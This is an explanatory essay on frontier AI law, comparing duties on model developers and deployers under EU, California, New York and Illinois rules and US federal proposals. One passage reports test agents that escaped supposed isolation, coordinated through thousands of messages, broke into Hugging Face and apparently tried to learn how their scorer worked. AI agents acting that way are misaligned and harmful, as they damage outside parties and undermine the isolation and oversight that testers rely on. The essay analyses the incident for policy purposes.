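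The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. C, which builds its interview tool on A's model, has the right to complain to the AI Office about A. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information can also lead to a fine.

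Much of the detail lies outside the Act. Until a European standard exists, providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and a provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code includes extensive requirements on misuse and cybersecurity. They also argue that wide discretion for providers and industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits. This is a reasonable worry about Article 55, because what "mitigate" requires depends heavily on documents that the industry helps to draft.

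### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the largest models. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and impose most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the model exceeds the threshold.

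California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and implement a risk document called a *frontier AI framework*. The law does not bar a release if the risk assessment turns out badly. In its findings, the Legislature gives more transparency as the aim and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

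Late amendments weakened the bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. State officials receive confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

New York came closer to a real limit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act in its original form barred a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and made the developer hire an independent auditor every year. The final version omits both. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

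The final act still forbids some releases. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This ban covers training as well as release, and it applies regardless of what the model can do. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest firm the rule covers.

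The rest of the act requires publication and reporting. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The new office that administers the act may consider further reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to block a model as too dangerous.

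Illinois restored the audit with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, and became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

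The auditor checks whether the developer followed the act's rules on its framework, publications and internal controls. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, and the act does not require the auditor to test it. If A's framework sets a high threshold for danger and A follows the framework, the auditor can report full compliance. An audit can still catch a developer that promised tests and never ran them. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check for this.

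| Text | What brings a developer within it | When release is unlawful | Other main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 10²⁶ FLOP and training cost above $100 million | unreasonable risk of critical harm | test, add safeguards, hire an auditor | vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | no express bar | evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | applies since August 2025 |
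| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | no bar based on ability | publish a framework and reports | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | same as SB 53 | no current disclosure statement | publish and follow a framework, report incidents | takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | same as SB 53 | no current disclosure statement | as in New York, plus a yearly audit | filing duty from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |

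### Thresholds set by companies

Leaving aside the American access restrictions of June 2026, none of the enacted texts in the table prohibits developers from releasing models that test above a set level of ability, although public debate often treats such laws as caps on what AI models may do. The numbers in these texts measure computation, money, time or the scale of a possible disaster. The European Commission can add benchmarks to its classification rules, but a model that exceeded one would only bring its provider under Article 55.

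The states let companies set the ability thresholds. New York requires each large developer to explain in detail how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Illinois has a similar rule. Neither state sets a minimum, so A and a competitor could choose different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is one such threshold. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework applied it, for example, to a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026. OpenAI's definition describes a dangerous ability much more specifically than anything in the five texts, but the company wrote the definition itself, judged that its model met it, and set the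 terms of the model's release.

A company's threshold can acquire some legal force. Under New York's act, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same maximums. Suppose A's framework rules out releasing any model that can complete a certain simulated attack. If A releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue, even though no legislature chose that test. This is probably the closest the three state laws come to a capability limit based on a tested ability.

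The penalty also gives A a reason to promise little, because a precise commitment, such as a firm threshold, is easier to break than a vague one and so carries more legal risk. A can change its framework too. Both states allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so A could raise its threshold, release the model the next day and publish its explanation weeks later.

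## The argument for binding the deployer

Many critics of capability limits want the law to bind whoever uses a system harmfully and to leave the training and release of models alone, rather than set better thresholds. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an article with this position as its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The argument has five premises.

1. Harm comes from use. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon, and that lawmakers have no separate regime for how manufacturers make hammers.
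2. The maker of a general tool cannot foresee or control every use. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, compares the creator of a model with the developer of a web browser, a calculator or a word processor.
3. The deployer knows the setting and the purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. California's governor, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
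4. Duties on makers deter useful and open tools. Perault expects them to burden startups most. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, expects developers to stop sharing their models.
5. The law can reach those who misuse the tool. Perault notes that statutes on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI.

If all five hold, the law should bind D (the employer that reads candidates' emotions) and E (who wants help with a cyberattack), but leave A free to train and publish its model.

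Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, including AI startups. Lighter duties on developers could raise the value of those investments. This is a reason to check his claims about cost, though it does not refute them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept the whole conclusion. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they make an exception for content such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones.

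Newsom's message is mixed too. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, which is a reason to cover more models rather than to exempt developers. He also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which puts its duties on developers.

### Harm without a harmful purpose

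Phishing illustrates the first premise. A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a malicious link or file, but its text may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model that writes the note is never given the linked page. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. To produce disinformation, a propagandist can similarly ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. No test of A's model could determine whether such output will do harm.

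The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is an exception to this pattern. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

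No outside customer had deployed these agents, and no person wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A defender of the first premise could reply that OpenAI was the deployer, because it ran the agents under its own authority. That fits the ordinary reading of the European definition, though not the Californian one. But if OpenAI was the deployer, binding the deployer here means binding the developer, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

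A ban defined by purpose would not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's purpose was to find out how well its models could hack, which regulators should want developers to do. Tighter isolation and closer monitoring might have helped, and the need for them depends on what the agents can do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) similarly distinguishes the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a car on certain roads in certain weather, from dangers that exist before anyone chooses a context, such as a model's ability to evade human control. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses and rules on models may both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. It proposes regulating large developers as companies instead.

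The same problem can arise with an outside deployer. Suppose D tells an agent to confirm a candidate's job history, and the agent breaks into a former employer's payroll system to do so. Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing the goal, which the human user still does, and choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. D chose a lawful goal and had no forbidden purpose, so the law could hold D responsible for the break-in only because D ran an unsafe agent.

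The incident shows that serious harm can occur even when no user intends it, so the first premise is true of many harms but not all. One incident cannot show how common such cases are.

### Hammers, word processors and models

Howard's comparison works best when the user already has the necessary skill and the model only saves time. A dishonest shopkeeper can write fake reviews without a model, just more slowly. But a capable model, unlike a word processor, might teach its user how to attack a power grid, and an agent might also carry out the attack.

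On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the relevant information is already on the internet. The hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them and spreading the weapon. This claim was about how much models helped in 2024, and it may stop being true as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to give early warning if AI becomes able to automate a complex cyberattack. Their position therefore depends on the kind of testing a capability limit would require, although they would use the results mainly to build defences outside the model.

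Their point about missing context is also weaker for agents. A model that writes one email is given little information about the plan behind it. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign may handle the list of targets, the fake login page and the stolen passwords. An attacker can hide the plan by splitting the work between separate accounts, but this takes effort and some skill. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a direct reply to the essay, accepts that many safety measures belong in the system or its setting but argues that others belong in the model.

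An AI developer, unlike a hammer manufacturer, can watch what customers do with its product, as long as they use the model on the developer's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable potential advantage of closed models, and think detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst reviewing an account can examine hundreds of requests together, while the model must accept or refuse each one as it arrives.

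A capability limit also does not require A to foresee every use. Fortune (2026) published an argument that nobody could test a model for every tool and context, since some of the tools do not yet exist. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is safe for everything, but A can still test for a few severe dangers, such as attacks on power grids.

Howell imagines a law that makes a carmaker responsible for preventing suicide bombers from using its cars. Such a law would be absurd, but SB 1047 concerned only a few very large harms and would have required much less.

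The law already puts duties on several parties over harm from cars. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web software project Drupal, describes some of them in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). American manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a victim can sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who then caused a crash. Buytaert favours open models and wants blocked releases to be rare, but he would still make developers responsible for testing and release decisions.

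The number of possible uses can also count against relying on use bans. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris told Canadian members of parliament that nobody could list everything people would do with ChatGPT. He thought that regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time would be a losing game for the more extreme risks. A legislature can ban only the uses it knows about, such as emotion recognition at work.

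### What the deployer knows and what the duties cost

The third premise is very convincing for D. Unlike A, D knows that it is judging job candidates, what happens to those who score badly, and whether there is a medical reason to measure their emotions. Model size may also be a poor guide to the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. Rules tied to a setting can also outlast changes in technology. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patient data.

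However, a user who knows the setting may not know the tool. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may be unaware of risks built in by its suppliers: the suppliers may keep the information confidential, they may not know about the risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when several components work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give suppliers duties that match what they know and control. In D's case, C would have to disclose the tool's known faults, and A would have to give C enough information to find them.

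Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup cannot. This is plausible in general, but it hardly applies to American laws on frontier models, which spare smaller developers most of their duties. SB 1047, too, covered only very expensive models. Use bans can also be expensive to comply with. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* notes that rules based on use may sound friendlier to the market but often have a far broader scope. A law on AI in hiring affects every employer that uses such a tool, unless it exempts some, whereas few companies train frontier models.

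Howell's worry about openness is more serious. She compares a developer with an artist who is legally liable for any offence or harm caused by other people's adaptations of a painting, and who would therefore show it to very few people. Similarly, A might keep its weights private to avoid blame for what strangers do with them, and small firms and researchers would lose a free model. How much is lost depends on how narrow the duty is. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies under their own control. Buytaert would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

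The fifth premise, that the law can reach those who misuse AI, fits misuse by established businesses. The US Federal Trade Commission banned fake product reviews without acting against the makers of models that can write them, as *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out with approval. D, too, has an address, money, records and employees who may complain, but E may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage. Prosecutors may also struggle to prove the state of mind that a crime requires if an agent does harm that nobody intended.

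Perault adds that existing laws forbid most harmful conduct and that governments mainly need to enforce them, perhaps with more technical training for prosecutors. If he is right, this counts against new use bans as well as capability limits. But in Texas, for example, no general rule stops D from scoring candidates' emotions, so a legislature that objects to the practice has to pass a new ban. "Regulate use" can therefore mean imposing new duties on deployers or just enforcing existing ones, and only the first gives candidates new protection.

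### Federal proposals to shield developers

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of non-binding recommendations to Congress, proposes turning part of the argument into federal law. States would not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If E used A's model to attack a hospital, a state could prosecute E but could not penalise A for the attack.

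The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares this possible shield with the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers. Another law firm, Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, distinguishes the shield from Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. The proposal would instead limit the penalties that states can impose.

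As worded, the shield would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because an AI agent is not a legal person and no third party took part. It may not cover a harm in which the user broke no law. It is also unclear whether a fine for leaving out a required safeguard would count as a penalty for a user's conduct.

In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, Tran (2026) discusses this last problem using the example of California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. She thinks a specific duty like this would probably survive. A broader duty to monitor users and adapt the safeguards would be easier for a developer to attack as punishment for what its users did, so states might avoid writing such duties. This question might not arise for a capability limit, because the White House also recommends barring states from regulating AI development.

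The recommendations could weaken use bans too. States would keep their general fraud, consumer protection and child protection laws, but they could not "unduly burden" uses of AI that would be lawful without it. A human interviewer may lawfully judge whether a candidate looks nervous, so a court might strike down a state ban on software that does the same. If Congress adopted both recommendations, it would protect A on the theory that D is the right party to bind, while making it harder for states to bind D.

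By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had put the framework into effect. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes section 9(b), which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for deployers and users.

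This is much narrower than a shield against liability for what third parties do. The bill would also replace developers' state duties with federal ones. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these include independent audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model whose development or use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

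Other proposals would make developers more liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would create a duty of care for chatbot developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, give the federal government power to block models, and override state AI laws.

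A general shield for developers looks unlikely to pass soon. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and a House Democrat's draft would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so bills that add duties for developers may fail as well.

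### The free-speech objection

Limits on publishing models also face a constitutional objection in the United States. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to prevent publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If model weights have the same protection, a rule that stops A from posting them online looks like censorship. A ban on D's emotion scoring restricts what D does to job candidates and seems to raise no such problem.

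Unlike source code, which programmers write and read, weights are billions of numbers that come out of training, and people publish them mainly so that others can run the model. Researchers do study weights, which gives the objection some force. But the law can still limit what protected software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs involved speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's function. A rule against releasing models that can carry out severe cyberattacks would also be aimed at function. Neither case concerned model weights, so a court could still decide differently.

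The objection also doesn't apply to much of a capability limit. A would publish just as much if the law required it to test its model, protect the weights from theft or isolate its agents during experiments. A duty to publish safety reports might raise a different objection, that the state was compelling A to speak.

Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is a separate question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, claiming the product was defective. According to Tran, the judge said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Higher courts may disagree. If they do not, chatbot companies will lose an important defence, but the ruling will not settle whether a developer has a right to publish a model's weights.

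Use bans can restrict speech too, sometimes more directly than capability limits do. A law against AI imitations of politicians, for example, might cover satire. The White House asks that any federal law on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness include exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting.

### The harms that suit a duty on deployers

The argument is strongest when the setting and purpose make a use harmful and the user is an institution that the authorities can identify. Emotion scoring at work meets both conditions. The same software may help a doctor, so a limit on A's model would burden the doctor to stop the employer, D. D chose the purpose, and inspectors can visit D, read its records and fine it. Police use of facial recognition and unfair scoring of benefit claimants are similar, although a state may be reluctant to punish its own agencies.

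The argument is much weaker for E's cyberattack, where the danger comes largely from expertise the model supplies, and for agents that do harm on their own. In those cases the deployer may be impossible to find, may not have wanted the result, or may be the developer itself.

Phishing falls between these cases, and neither duty works well against it. Its harm depends on the sender's purpose, as the argument requires, but the sender usually hides, and a developer cannot prevent phishing without also blocking ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

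## The argument for binding the developer

The argument for binding developers starts with harms so large or irreversible that punishment afterwards comes too late. A bank can refund a victim of phishing, but there is no comparable remedy for an engineered pandemic. The people most likely to cause such harms may have no money, hide from the police or not fear punishment. The developers of the strongest models, by contrast, are few and visible, and may be able to prevent some harms more cheaply than anyone who deploys or uses the models.

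*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of this argument. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper describes three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not found. Users may get around its safeguards. The model may also spread, because the developer publishes it, a competitor reproduces it or a thief steals it. Rules for particular settings, such as power stations or police forces, would leave a gap because they bind organisations that regulators can already identify. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are harder to regulate, and they outnumber developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but running a trained model cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than build one.

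Anderljung and colleagues want governments to set safety standards for the strongest models, enforce them, perhaps through licences, and require developers to register and report. Each developer would assess a model's risks with help from outside experts, and the results would determine whether it released the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought no released model yet appeared able to threaten public safety on the scale they feared. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to class GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity suggests that this has changed.

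The argument has gained prominent supporters since then. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 that makes all providers of advanced AI "accountable to shared thresholds". It leaves governments to set the thresholds. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the signatories include current or former staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Baidu, and want limits on both what AI systems may do and what people may do with them. They therefore support use bans as well as duties on developers.

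Teichmann also wants to bind both parties, but for reasons that do not depend on catastrophe. He would assign duties according to who controls the risk, who can foresee it, who benefits from the technology and who can act. Firm A, which trained the model, controls its design, can foresee that someone will try to write malware with it, profits from selling it and employs people who can test it. But these principles sometimes place the duty on different parties. A may profit when D, the employer, scores candidates' emotions, but D could stop the practice far more easily.

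### The cheapest avoider and the wrongdoer who cannot pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the party able to avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, even if another party was more to blame.

Suppose that attackers using A's model would do $100 million of damage a year to a country's 2,000 hospitals. Each hospital could spend $20,000 on better defences. A could check who its customers are and monitor their accounts. Or A could remove the model's hacking ability, which would also deprive honest security firms of a useful tool. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

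| Precaution | Cost, including lost benefits | Damage that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Every hospital improves its defences | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| A checks and monitors its customers | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| A removes the ability | 60 | 10 | 70 |

A can prevent the harm at the lowest cost because one set of checks protects every hospital. But A should check its customers rather than remove the ability, even though removing it would prevent more damage. For emotion scoring, comparing costs in the same way favours binding D, who only has to switch off a feature.

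The cheapest avoider of a deliberate attack is the attacker, who can simply choose not to attack. The law already forbids the attack, but the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this may not be enough, because people cannot pay more than they own. Suppose E, the private individual who wants help with a cyberattack, has $10,000 and hopes to make $5,000 from an attack that would cost a hospital $50 million. If there is a one in ten chance that a court makes E pay, E loses $1,000 on average. Raising the damages to $1 billion would not change this. Prison deters some people whom damages do not, but it may not deter an attacker who lives abroad or is willing to die.

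The same problem can affect A. Suppose A is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average harm is $1 billion a year. If A only has to pay after a disaster, it can lose at most its $10 billion, or an average of $10 million a year. So it has no financial reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent far more harm than it costs. This is a reason to impose duties before a disaster instead of relying on victims to sue afterwards.

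Shavell also cautioned in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works less well when firms know much more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them. AI developers usually know far more about their models than governments do, so a detailed rule could require the wrong safeguards. Duties to test and report can narrow this gap, though tests may miss dangerous abilities.

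Developers may not fear penalties either. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht worries that a developer in a commercial or geopolitical race will break the rules and accept the consequences. New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions from an early release, so a regulator might need the power to stop the release.

### Support from critics of present harms

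People who worry more about bias, privacy and corporate power than about catastrophe have also wanted duties on developers. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from many requirements, because those requirements applied only to high-risk uses. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued that the Act should not exclude general-purpose AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals signed in support.

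Gebru and colleagues were concerned with harms they said were already happening. A model may produce hate speech, or reveal phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from its training data. Products built on the model can inherit these faults. For example, if A's model misunderstands some accents, the interview tool that C builds on it may score candidates with those accents lower. D may notice the pattern but cannot inspect A's training data or retrain the model. A profits from the tool without having to answer for the fault.

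Gebru and colleagues also objected to a compromise proposed by the Council of the EU, which would have let a developer avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform people how companies use their data. BSA, a software industry group, opposed including general-purpose AI, arguing that this would defeat the main objective of an act designed around well-defined high-risk uses.

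Anderljung and colleagues mainly fear dishonest users like E, so they want developers to find dangerous abilities and restrict access to them. Gebru and colleagues want to protect the public from faults that even an honest firm like D cannot fix, so they focus on training data and design. They would also cover many more models, including ordinary statistical models that a public agency could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They want civil society to help decide how to evaluate these models. Most of their proposals would place duties on developers without limiting capabilities, because a weak model can be biased too.

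They overstate their case by claiming that only changes to the model can address these harms. C could filter phone numbers out of the model's answers, and D could stop using an unfair tool. But if 1,000 firms build on A's model, each would have to find and work around a fault that A might be able to correct once. A may therefore be the cheapest avoider even when the harm is neither catastrophic nor deliberate.

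### Abilities that serve both attack and defence

Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can repair it or exploit it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use them. Leicht makes the broader point that a model able to explain things well enough to tutor children may also teach criminals, and that a developer may be unable to remove one ability without losing the other.

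Leicht fears that fraud investigators, biosecurity experts and trade unions would each demand restrictions on the harm they know best, while few people would lobby for the benefits those restrictions prevented. He would rather accept some scams, job losses and easier crimes than regulate AI one effect at a time. Those harms are serious, and he does not show that the benefits would outweigh them. But he is right that lawmakers should weigh what honest users would lose. In the hospital example, once that loss is counted, removing the ability is no better than leaving the defence to the hospitals.

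A developer could also let defenders use the model before the public does. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a newly discovered flaw secret until the affected company has had time to repair it. A could give its model to the hospitals' security firms before offering it to the public. This would probably work better against hacking than against pathogens, because a software company can distribute a repair within days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop and produce.

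The delay would help only until someone else built a similar model. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which performed better on a wide range of tests. In biology, researchers took two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. A duty on A might therefore give defenders a few months to a couple of years, or less if a foreign developer published a comparable model.

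### The model as an object of regulation

Even if developers are the right party to bind, regulating their models may be a mistake. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with tools built for one task. Tools that judge job applicants, borrowers or tenants all affect decisions about people, so one law can require them to be fair and to give reasons. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce software, each of which raises different concerns. These uses have little in common except the model's technical features, such as its size or training computation, which are poor guides to harm. The paper concludes that rules on models tend to be broad but shallow.

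They also warn that companies can design around technical rules. When the EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting genetic material, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky. A developer could similarly choose a training method that produces the same dangerous ability with less computation than the law's threshold.

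This is a good argument against trying to prevent every harm through one set of rules for models. It is weaker against a rule about one severe danger, and Wang and colleagues allow for that. They would accept technical rules if three conditions hold:

- rules on uses and their effects are impractical;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits outweigh the costs.

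They give catastrophic harm as a case where acting only after the effects appear could be too late. They also note that developers are few and can still control their systems after release. The second condition requires evidence, so a vague fear that a powerful model might do something terrible would not be enough.

Their third recommendation is to examine every step that leads to a harm, including those that do not involve AI. Many steps of a biological attack are physical, as Narayanan and Kapoor also stress, so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and require security in laboratories. These checks may be cheaper than limits on models, and they also stop attackers who do not use AI. But AI could weaken the checks by finding a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled ingredients, or by reducing the time and skill needed.

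A cyberattack requires no dangerous materials, so no supplier can stop one by refusing a sale. In this respect, the case for binding developers is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although a pandemic could do far more damage.

### Competition between large and small firms

Duties on developers could protect large firms from competitors. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. A licensing requirement could be a greater obstacle, since a new company might wait months for permission while established firms sold their models.

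Anderljung and colleagues considered licences in a paper on which not every author endorsed every claim. Some of them worked for companies that might benefit from licensing, although the paper also warns against overregulation.

The revenue threshold in American state laws protects small competitors, but it would also exempt a small firm that trained a dangerous model from most duties. Lowering the threshold would cover more such firms but would also burden more small competitors.

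The market for the largest models was concentrated before these laws existed. Wang and colleagues attribute the leading developers' power to the enormous amounts of computation and data that training requires. A reporting duty on only the largest firms would probably have little effect on competition, but requiring every developer to have a licence could make entering the market much harder.

### Regulating the company

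*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment essay on regulating large developers as companies, offers a way to limit duties to the largest firms. One example is a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier.

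Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that computation thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The model could improve its answers by using more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Legislatures would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to create artificial training data. A company's spending is easier to follow, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to change more slowly than the technology.

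Regulating the company could also address dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. A company might own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the danger might arise only when someone used the two together. A company-wide duty could require the company to protect its secrets, vet its staff and isolate its agents during tests. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the need to isolate agents.

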